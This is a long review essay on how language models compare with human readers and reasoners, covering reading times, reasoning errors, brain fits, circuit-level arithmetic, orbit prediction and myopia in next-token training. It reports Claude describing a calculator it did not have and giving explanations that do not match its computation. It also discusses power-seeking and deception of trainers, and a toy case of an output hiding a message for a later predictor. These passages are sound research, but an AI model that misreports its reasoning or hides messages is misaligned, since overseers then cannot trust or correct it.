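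Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better, but this relationship reversed with more powerful models. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen show both trends in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, using data from people who read stories and articles at their own pace and eye-tracking data from people who read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler (2023) found the best fit at about two billion training tokens, which is very little by current standards.

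Oh and Linzen argue that recent models predict text too well to serve as models of human readers, partly because they memorise so much of their training data. Someone who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born will slow down at "Tupelo" in a sentence about his birthplace, while a large model gives the word a high probability. By age 12, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A model can memorise some passages after training on them only a few times.

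The reading data fit this explanation. Proper names were much more predictable to the models than to readers, and the gap was wider for larger models. Training on some biology or physics text helped a model predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much of it made the fit worse again, as if the model could now predict the text better than the experts could.

Oh and Linzen also point to short-term memory. A transformer can access any earlier word in its input, and this record does not fade. When a passage occurs twice in a text, a model may predict each word of the second occurrence with a probability close to one, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage exactly.

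A better short-term memory would also explain why models have less trouble with confusing grammar. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they mistake the nearby "table" for the subject. Transformers make this kind of error far less often. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "man" for a noun and get stuck at "the boat", because "man" is actually the verb and "the old" is its subject. Surprisal from current models predicts only a mild slowdown for such garden-path sentences. Perhaps the models keep both readings available, while a person commits to one.

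The slowdown on garden-path sentences may have another explanation, however. A reader who has misunderstood a sentence may have to go back and reinterpret it, which takes time that next-word probabilities don't reflect. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) argued that single-stage prediction cannot explain the size of the slowdown. If they are right, a model with a poorer memory would still underestimate it, because the model would lack a process for correcting a misreading.

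Experiments that weaken a model's memory provide more direct evidence. Several teams found that surprisal fits reading times better when a model gives more weight to recent words or sees only the last few. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found that a human-like fading memory made the fit worse, although it helped the model learn language. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their hypothesis observational and preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They propose asking readers what they already know about a subject and then timing them as they read about it.

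Models can improve at predicting text and also fit human reading times better. Eisape (2025), in *Language Comprehension, Production, and Reasoning in Humans and Neural Language Models*, trained models to match the words that people supply when they continue a sentence. This training improved both measures, apparently because people's guesses contained useful information that the models had not yet learned.

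### Why base models can still improve on Psych-201

Base models have become better at predicting participants in Psych-201, but as models have become better at predicting text, they have become worse at explaining reading times. These results are compatible because the models predict different things. In Psych-201, the model predicts what the participant did, so a lower loss always means that its probabilities are closer to human behaviour. In a reading study, the model predicts a text that someone else wrote, and researchers use its surprisal as a substitute for the reader's. As the model gets better at predicting the text, its surprisal can become less like the reader's.

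Suppose only one person in five knows where Elvis was born. A model that gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 will not predict that most readers hesitate at the word. But if an experiment asks people to name the city and records their answers, the ideal model of those answers gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest among the cities that people wrongly guess. It can do this even if it could give the right answer itself, just as a teacher can predict a pupil's mistake.

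Similarly, a model with an exact record of a long experiment can use it to predict the responses of a participant who has forgotten most of the earlier trials. Better scores on Psych-201 therefore do not show that base models are acquiring human limits. Scores could improve even as models and people become less alike in how they process the same material.

### Shared errors in reasoning

Models repeat some human errors even where they reason better than people. Eisape compared models and people on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All bakers are runners; some runners are singers". Many people might conclude that some bakers are singers, which does not follow. The order of the premises also affects people's answers, although it makes no difference to what follows. The models answered more accurately than people, yet they showed the same effect of premise order and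 several other human patterns of error unrelated to overall accuracy.

Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found another shared pattern, called a content effect. People are more likely to accept an argument as valid if they already believe its conclusion, and language models' reasoning is also affected by what an argument is about. Such patterns are better evidence of human-likeness than a similar number of mistakes, because a system could fail in many ways that do not depend on the order of the premises or on what is believable. But they do not establish that models and people reason by the same method. A model might be affected by the order of the premises because it learned from people who reason that way, or because it also takes in the premises one after the other.

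Post-training seems to remove some of these errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that human-like intuitive mistakes emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. In a standard example of such a mistake, people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many say the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5. The disappearance of these mistakes in ChatGPT agrees with the Psych-201 result that post-training especially worsens the fit on reasoning tasks.

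However, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that language models show stronger biases than people in moral decisions. Greater rationality therefore cannot explain all the differences between assistants and people.

### A comparison across 258 experiments

The broadest comparison of 2026, *COGGYM*, covers everyday reasoning, such as working out what someone wants, who is to blame for an accident or where a falling object will land. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format, so that models and people would receive the same instructions and questions, and then tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026.

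Wu and colleagues' main measure is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. It is 1 if the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with people's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. To see how high a model could reasonably score, they also split the participants into two halves and compared the halves, correcting for the smaller group size.

| Material | Best model's R² | Human halves' R² |
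|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The best models thus capture much of the pattern in people's judgements but still miss a good deal of it. Faulty data do not seem to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages agreed with the original ones at an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini could name the source paper for about 17% of the experiments it was asked about, but it did not match people's judgements significantly better when it recognised the paper.

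Models also vary less than people, and tend to give nearly the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the models to estimate how answers would be distributed. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best model's distribution on text was 0.10 away from people's, while the two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart.

Larger models matched people more closely in text, images and video. Post-training has been found to worsen a given model's fit, but a larger or better base model can more than make up for a small loss. The fit to people improved much more slowly than the same models' performance in mathematics, science and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that those subjects are easy to train on because a program can check the answers, while many questions about blame or intention have no agreed answer.

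The researchers also considered whether the models diverged from people because the models reasoned better. Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy figures. In those, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also matched people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. So greater ability does not explain the mismatch in these experiments. But the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that people do well, and the result may not carry over to tasks such as reading, where a model's memory gives it a large advantage.

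## Whether models compute answers the way people do

A model could match people on all 258 of those experiments and still reach its answers by steps that no person takes. More test questions help, because different methods usually make mistakes on different questions. But two methods can also differ in ways that don't affect their answers.

Researchers therefore also look inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. Software can record all of them, whereas nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain. Researchers can also change some activations partway through a computation and see how the answer changes. They need such experiments because a network may contain information that it never uses. For example, even if researchers can work out an author's age from the activations, they have to check that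 changing those activations changes the model's predictions before concluding that the age affects them.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Brain recordings allow the most direct comparison with people. Participants read or listen to sentences while a scanner or implanted electrodes record activity in the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The researchers then run the same sentences through a language model and try to predict the recordings from its activations. If x₁ to x_k are the activations for a sentence, the predicted response at one place in the brain is

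b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k

Ridge regression chooses the weights w₁ to w_k and the constant b that minimise

Σ(recorded − predicted)² + λ(w₁² + … + w_k²)

The first sum measures prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with many activations and few sentences would fit the noise in the recordings. The researchers then test the predictions on passages not used to fit the weights, and the score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

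Even a perfect model of the language network could not score 1, because recordings are noisy and brains differ. Researchers therefore divide the model's score by a noise ceiling, which they estimate by predicting one participant's brain activity from that of the other participants. If the model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.15, and predictions from other people's brains correlate at 0.30, the model's final score is 0.5.

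AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used this method to follow models through training. They tested eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using copies that the developers had saved at 34 stages of training over about 300 billion tokens. For roughly the first 128 million tokens, the models predicted brain activity no better than they had before training. The fit then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed level. Model size did not reliably predict fit when the regression used the same number of activations from each model.

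The researchers compared this curve with the models' scores on two groups of tests. The first tested grammar, typically by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair such as "the keys are rusty" and "the keys is rusty". The second tested world knowledge and reasoning, including questions about physical objects and social situations. Grammar scores levelled off early, as the brain fit did, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving. Grammar scores also predicted the brain fit significantly better than knowledge and reasoning scores did.

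A model's resemblance to the brain's language network is weak evidence that it thinks as people do. This network responds selectively to language and not to arithmetic, and people who lose their language after damage to it can still reason and do mathematics. People therefore seem to do much of their thinking elsewhere in the brain.

The link with grammar is also only a correlation. Any ability that a model acquires early and then stops improving would follow the brain fit about as closely. Kauf and colleagues (2023) had concluded that word meanings contribute more than syntax to the similarity between models and brains.

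Even untrained models, with random parameters, scored about half as well as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the untrained models' fit came mainly from the way their architecture combines information from several words. The regression adds further uncertainty because it picks out any information in the activations that helps predict brain activity, whether or not the model uses it.

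A model's fit to brain activity and to behaviour can also diverge, so it can become less human-like by one measure while holding steady by the other. Up to about two billion tokens of training, models that predicted brain activity better also matched human reading times better. Later in training this relationship faded, and in the larger models it became negative.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a step-by-step comparison, which brain scores do not, because schoolbooks spell out at least one human method. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper on the website Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced a way to follow a model's computation on a single input. The method replaces some of the model's components with substitutes that imitate them. These substitutes consist of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers can then draw a graph of which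 features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the version with substitutes, they check important steps by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

The researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it completed "36+59=". They found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated another feature for a sum near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by four and still lead to the right sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

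At school, children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1, so they cannot finish the tens column until they know the carry. Claude's rough estimate of the sum needs no carry, so Claude can compute it at the same time as the last digit. This suits a network with a fixed number of layers, which can do many computations within each layer but only a limited number in sequence.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. But a graph of its answer in that conversation showed the same features as before. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add through whatever adjustments lowered the loss, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

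Claude's written reasoning only sometimes matches its computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that Claude computed the square root of 64, as it had written. When another required the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one and seems to have guessed. Anyone who relies on readable reasoning for safety therefore has to check whether it matches the computation.

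Claude's method of addition partly resembles how people add. Most people also know the one-digit addition table by heart, and many round 59 to 60 when they add in their heads. The experiment compares Claude with people's written method, and nobody has a similarly detailed graph of how a person does the sum.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of scientific references, for instance, it becomes active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model has to add 6 and 9 to predict the final digit. A person looking up the reference would probably just read the date. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

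Claude's steps looked much more familiar in a medical case. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for these findings activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, so Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor might well take the same steps, although this was a textbook case and the graph captured only part of the computation.

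### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three other models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers below 100. The models answered between 77% and 98% of the problems correctly. Each represents a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 6, 16 and 36, share a position. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

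To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59 this gives the following.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight-line component can then distinguish 95 from 195. A network doesn't need to handle the angles directly, because the sines and cosines for the two numbers determine those for their sum, for example through cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

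The smaller circles are useful because one unit on the circle of period 100 is only 3.6 degrees, so a slightly inaccurate computation would give the wrong number. On the circle of period 10, one unit is 36 degrees, which makes the last digit easy to read. This resembles how Claude computes a rough size separately from an exact last digit. The two accounts may partly describe the same kind of mechanism, though they come from different models and different methods.

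Kantamneni and Tegmark also located the stages of addition in GPT-J. Components called attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into the answer.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number, such as 21 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They replaced the activations for 21 with values calculated from a helix for 36, and measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. For comparison, they inserted the model's original activations for 36, and a generic statistical summary of those activations with as many dimensions as the helix. They did the same with other kinds of problem.

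| Problem | Original activations | Helix | Generic summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real activations for addition and subtraction, and did better than the generic summary. It did worse for multiplication and division, so the models probably also represent numbers in some way that the helix doesn't capture.

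Researchers also disagree about whether models do arithmetic by a single, orderly method. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use many separate heuristics, carried out by particular neurons, rather than a definite algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some very small networks trained on a related form of addition use a different procedure from the clock-like one. Networks with similar architectures can thus learn the same sums in different ways.

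### Which things seem alike

Much of what people mean by thinking involves concepts, which are harder to analyse than arithmetic. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, compared how people and 77 openly available models organise 128 everyday objects. The models answered questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a parrot or a taxi. The researchers used 35,000 answers from each model to build a 30-dimensional map that placed similar objects close together. They then compared each map with one based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people.

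Instruction-tuned models and models with larger attention heads were among the closest to people, while the number of parameters mattered little. The instruction-tuning result seems to contradict the Psych-201 result on post-training, but Psych-201 concerned individual choices, while the map reflects broad patterns over thousands of answers. A base model may do worse simply because it has more trouble answering a direct question in the required form.

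Studdiford and colleagues built the maps entirely from answers. This let them give models and people much the same test, and researchers have no general way to decide which layers of different models to compare with people. The results show that some models group objects roughly as people do, but not how the models store those groupings.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the underlying law.

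Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the positions of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small amount of further training to output the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. A network that already represented the forces should learn this easily, but the transformer's forces were badly wrong. The formulas the researchers found to describe them looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

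Vafa and colleagues call this kind of test an inductive bias probe because it shows how a network generalises from a little new data. They also applied it to models trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model briefly on a few labelled games and checked how it labelled others. They repeated this with many sets of random labels and calculated two quantities.

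R = probability of the same label, for two games that reach the same position

D = 1 − probability of the same label, for two games that reach different positions

A model that had learned the board would score high on both R and D, while one that always answered 1 would have a perfect R and a D of zero. The Othello models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits their training, because a model can predict the next move well by identifying the legal moves, without representing the full board.

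Kepler also predicted orbits without knowing about gravity, so the transformer's failure does not make it unlike people. But the experiment does undermine the idea that a system must understand the causes of whatever it predicts accurately.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. The model never fully learned which positions were close together, so it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

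Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numerical coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions it saw in training, which made it less likely that small errors would build up as it extended an orbit. This version learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. The researchers then limited how far back it could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position approximately from its last two:

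r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

Here r is the position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse and extend it without calculating this pull. The last few positions alone don't cover enough of the curve for that, and Liu and colleagues found that a network given only those positions represented the forces instead.

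The orbits were idealised, with a fixed sun, and the experimenters knew which law they hoped to find. Still, networks trained on the same prediction task learned one of two methods, depending on how much of the past they could access. People remember far less of a text than a transformer can access, so people and models might also learn different methods from the same text.

### The dispute over convergence

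People who expect models to develop human methods often argue that hard tasks have few good solutions, so two systems that master the same hard task should end up resembling each other. Some researchers call this the contravariance principle. It implies little about easy tasks such as adding two small numbers, which many methods can handle, but it applies much better to language, which is hard.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of an earlier article, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a cautious form of this view. They point to vision, where artificial networks trained to recognise objects have developed representations with striking parallels in the brain. They also cite evidence that language models, like people, represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, even though the models are trained only on strings of words.

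Researchers have tested which rule networks learn for turning statements into questions. From "the dog can swim", a learner might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Both rules give "can the dog swim?" For "the dog that is barking can swim", the first rule gives "is the dog that barking can swim?" and only the second gives the right question. McCoy and colleagues (2018) found that an older kind of network learned the wrong rule. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the right one. Networks can evidently learn the human rule, but whether they do depends on their training.

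One critic, Resnik, doubts that language models and people use the same methods. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything that people have ever written, and sees no reason why the processes in their brains should correspond to those in ours. He also thinks the comparison with vision fails, because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process grammar, meaning and other aspects of language largely together. Two other critics, Nair and Phillips, accept that language models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is, but they distinguish this from finding out what a reader's mind does at each step.

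Resnik also points out that sharks locate prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echoes, so two animals can solve the same problem by unrelated means. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a dolphin scientist would still learn a great deal from a shark whose brain was easy to examine. That is a good reason to study language models, but it does not support the human-likeness assumption, because the shark would be just as interesting if its method had nothing in common with the dolphin's. Futrell and Mahowald also accept that convergence has not been shown to have happened just because it is possible.

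Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, makes a more modest comparison, of how people and models learn rather than how they compute answers. He argues that if AI is a useful model of human learning, it suggests that people learn largely by gradually correcting errors, whatever circuits they use. He leaves open whether AI is such a model, pending further evidence. But learning in similar ways would not guarantee computing answers in similar ways, since the transformers that fitted ellipses and those that calculated forces all learned by correcting errors.

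### Concepts that people may lack

Even if models converge with each other, they may not converge with people. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that increasingly capable networks tend towards a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, cite a later analysis in which correcting for model size greatly weakened the evidence for a shared overall structure, although the models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could share a concept that people do not have.

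The main claim of Pierucci and colleagues is that language models may use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of the argument is mathematical. Finite descriptions can be listed one after another, so there are only countably many of them. There are uncountably many ways to divide up an infinite set of possible internal states, so most of these divisions have no description. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have a finite number of states and that most of the possible divisions play no part in what a model computes. The same argument would apply to the states of a human brain, so it does not show that models are stranger than people.

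Their point about research methods is more persuasive. To find a concept in a model, researchers usually start with one they already have, such as truthfulness, and collect examples with and without it. Even when software finds features without labeled examples, people tend to judge each feature by whether they can describe it. These methods would mostly find familiar concepts even if a model contained many others.

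Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first look for internal structures that recur reliably and affect the output when changed, and only then ask what the structures mean. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to an unexpected turn at the end of a musical phrase, and to a late step in a program that changes its result. "A surprise" might describe it only roughly. If a structure had consistent effects but every description of it failed, it would be a good candidate for an alien concept. They do not present a confirmed example.

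A concept can be familiar even when a model represents it in an unfamiliar form. GPT-J represents ordinary numbers using four circles and a line, which people do not consciously do. A model could therefore have familiar concepts but use unfamiliar procedures, and someone who checked only whether it had the concept of a number would miss the difference.

### The global-workspace finding

In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, specialised processes in the brain work mostly unconsciously, and a small part of the information becomes available to all of them at once. People can report this information and reason about it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a form of global workspace in language models.

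According to the summary by Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues used a technique called the Jacobian lens to identify patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the text. The technique is named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space, and they distinguish it from the rest of the model's internal activity by its influence on what the model can put into words.

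This could help auditors, who might find familiar ideas in the J-space that the model had not written down. But it is only limited evidence that the model thinks like a person. The technique looks for patterns that affect later words, so it is unsurprising that the model can express the patterns it finds. In Baars's theory, being able to report something is also just one consequence of making it widely available in the brain. And a shared workspace is not distinctively human, since Baars took the idea partly from 1970s speech-recognition software, in which separate programs exchanged results on a common "blackboard".

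A workspace also reveals little about how its contents got there. The answer 95 could appear in the J-space whether a model had carried the 1, combined a rough size with a last digit, or turned several circles. People often cannot say how they reached an answer either, so a model and a person might both hold the result in a workspace but have reached it through hidden and quite different processes.

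## Three meanings of myopia in next-token training

Calling next-token training short-sighted, or myopic, can mean three different things, and the training encourages only one of them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) distinguishes the three. Cognitive myopia means that a model computes nothing about the future. Prediction myopia means that at each position in a text, the model uses all its computation to predict the next token accurately and none to predict later tokens. Consequence-blindness means that the effects of producing an output don't influence which output the model selects. GPT-4 generated most of the post's wording, but readers can check most of the claims because they follow from the training procedure.

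| Kind of myopia | What the model would never do | Does text-prediction training encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Work out what is likely to come later | No, because this often helps to predict the next token |
| Prediction myopia | Compute something for the sake of later tokens | No, because the losses on later tokens also adjust earlier computation |
| Consequence-blindness | Choose a token for its effect on what follows | Yes, because the text already exists |

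Writers often use "myopic" without saying which of these they mean. Hubinger and colleagues assume a predictor that does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict, and they call it myopic for that reason. This kind of myopia is consequence-blindness, and a predictor with it can still think far ahead.

### Thinking ahead to predict one token

Suppose the training text records a chess game between strong players, and the next token is White's move. White gives up a queen and wins by force four moves later. A model that only counts the pieces would score the move as a blunder and might give it a probability of 1/64, a loss of 6 bits. A model that works out Black's replies might give it 1/2, a loss of 1 bit. Looking several moves ahead lowers the loss on this one token by 5 bits, so training would reward it even if no later token counted toward the loss.

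The same is true of ordinary prose. A letter from a university opens with "Congratulations" or "Unfortunately" depending on the decision it goes on to report. Because people plan, and a model has to predict what they write, Hubinger and colleagues expect language models to acquire the ability to plan for the long term, even if the models use it only for prediction.

Training rewards thinking ahead only to the extent that it improves the prediction of the next token, and other methods may improve that prediction as much. A model could recognise the queen sacrifice from similar games without working out any replies. The argument refutes the claim that a loss on one token discourages all thought about the future, but it doesn't establish how much a given model thinks ahead.

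### How later tokens train earlier computation

A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position use the activations that the layer below produced at earlier positions. The model can therefore use something it computed at the second token when it predicts the tenth.

Gradient descent follows these connections backwards. To show the effect, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position has its own copy of the parameters. In a text with three positions, call the copies θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. The first loss depends only on θ₁, the second on θ₁ and θ₂, and the third on all three. A real transformer has one set of parameters, so its gradient is the sum of all the terms:

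Own predictions: ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃

Later predictions: ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂

The terms in the lower line adjust the computation at one position so as to improve the prediction at a later one. This is why the training does not encourage prediction myopia. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on post-training, writes out the main route from a loss at position k back to an earlier position t as a product of three factors:

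∂ℓₖ/∂hₖ × ∂hₖ/∂hₜ × ∂hₜ/∂θ

Here h stands for the activations at a position. The factors measure how much the later loss depends on the activations at k, how much the activations at k depend on those at t, and how much the activations at t depend on the parameters.

A text of 64 tokens has 64 gradient terms for own predictions and 2,016 for later ones. Wu and colleagues measured both groups at successive stages in the training of Pythia-410M, and the gradient from own predictions was consistently larger despite having far fewer terms.

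None of these terms involves the choice of a token, because each prediction in training starts from the true text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes this practice, called teacher forcing, from generation, in which the model reads its own earlier outputs. Under teacher forcing, what a network computes at one position can affect its losses at later positions, but its output at that position cannot.

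### A toy model with a shared encoder

Caspar Oesterheld separated these effects with a toy model in a comment on janus's post. Each training example consists of an input x and two symbols, z₁ and z₂. An encoder f turns x into a summary. One predictor, g₁, uses the summary to predict z₁. Another, g₂, uses the summary and the true z₁ to predict z₂. The loss on each symbol trains f and that symbol's predictor.

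Suppose z₁ is 0 in 30% of the examples and 1 in the rest. The next symbol is certain after a 0, but after a 1 it is equally likely to be any of eight symbols, so the lowest possible expected loss there is 3 bits. It might seem that g₁ could reduce g₂'s loss by predicting 0 more often.

| Probability that g₁ gives to 0 | Loss on z₁ (bits) | Loss on z₂ (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 2.98 |
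| 0.9 | 2.37 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

If the model exaggerates the chance of a 0, the first loss gets much worse and the second stays the same, because 70% of the examples still contain a 1. Training therefore penalises the model for trying to steer.

The result would be different if z₂ followed from a symbol that g₁ had generated itself. If g₁ generated 0 nine times in ten, the loss on z₂ would fall to 0.30 bits and the total to 2.67, which is lower than the accurate predictor's 2.98. In Oesterheld's model, g₁ still would not learn to do this, because the loss on z₂ is never used to adjust g₁. But that loss is used to adjust f, which could learn to produce summaries that lead g₁ to generate 0, unless the software blocked the gradient along that path.

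Oesterheld also considered whether g₁ might hide a message in its output. Let z₁ be the xth Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so for x = 10 the correct answers are 55 and 89. If g₂ were too weak to compute 89 from x, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, and g₂ could read off 34, the previous Fibonacci number, and add it to 55. Training does not produce this behavior, because g₂ receives the true 55 instead of g₁'s output, and the extra digits make g₁'s prediction less accurate.

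But the encoder serves both predictors. Suppose x contains two unrelated facts, A and B, and the summary has room for only one. With neither fact, each predictor is right 50% of the time. Fact A raises g₁'s accuracy on z₁ to 75%, and fact B raises g₂'s accuracy on z₂ to 100%.

| What the summary contains | Loss on z₁ (bits) | Loss on z₂ (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
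| Fact B | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both, if there were room | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Training leads the encoder to keep fact B, which raises the loss on the first symbol by 0.19 bits but lowers the loss on the second by a whole bit. An encoder trained on the first loss alone would have kept fact A. An encoder with room for both facts doesn't face this tradeoff. Another commenter asked whether even a model with unlimited capacity would trade accuracy now for accuracy later, and Oesterheld answered that it would not.

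In a transformer, later positions can use what the lower layers computed, so those layers are like the shared encoder. No other position uses the output of the final layer, so only a position's own prediction trains the last step of its computation.

### What consequence-blindness would rule out

Consequence-blindness matters most for safety because, as janus argues, it would remove a model's instrumental reasons for seeking power or deceiving its trainers. A model can think about the future, or store a result for use twenty tokens later, without having such reasons. So the no-planning assumption can be false of a model's computation and still true of its aims.

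The toy model supports this only for the outputs that training rewards, since a system that cares about consequences could also reach a low loss. Oesterheld added that the inductive bias might in principle favour a model that understands its own situation and is far from myopic. A model that doesn't care about consequences can still produce text by a character who seeks power, since such characters are common in human writing. The argument also holds only if the model's outputs did not influence the training text, which is no longer true once developers train on text that models wrote.

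Prediction myopia is still worth measuring. If the computation at every step were used only to predict the next token, a model could work on a long-term plan only when the plan also helped predict that token, and researchers would find the model's internal computation easier to interpret.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Activations at one position often contain information that the model uses later. janus cites ROME, an interpretability study that found that language models retrieve facts about a subject as soon as its name appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to recall where the tower is, although the next word is almost certainly "is". janus takes this as evidence that the model is preparing for later tokens.

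Wu and colleagues describe two possible explanations for such findings. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something useless for the current token because it will help with a later one. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to help later too. The Eiffel Tower example fits either explanation. Many texts follow "the Eiffel Tower" with "in Paris", so recalling the city may help predict the very next word, even if "is" is more likely.

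They separated the two by training models without the gradient terms that run from later losses to earlier positions. Such a model can still use its earlier activations, but it is myopic by construction because training never adjusts those activations to be more useful later. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach. If the breadcrumbs account is right, the gap should be small, because the information left by earlier predictions is nearly as useful to later predictions as information computed specifically for them.

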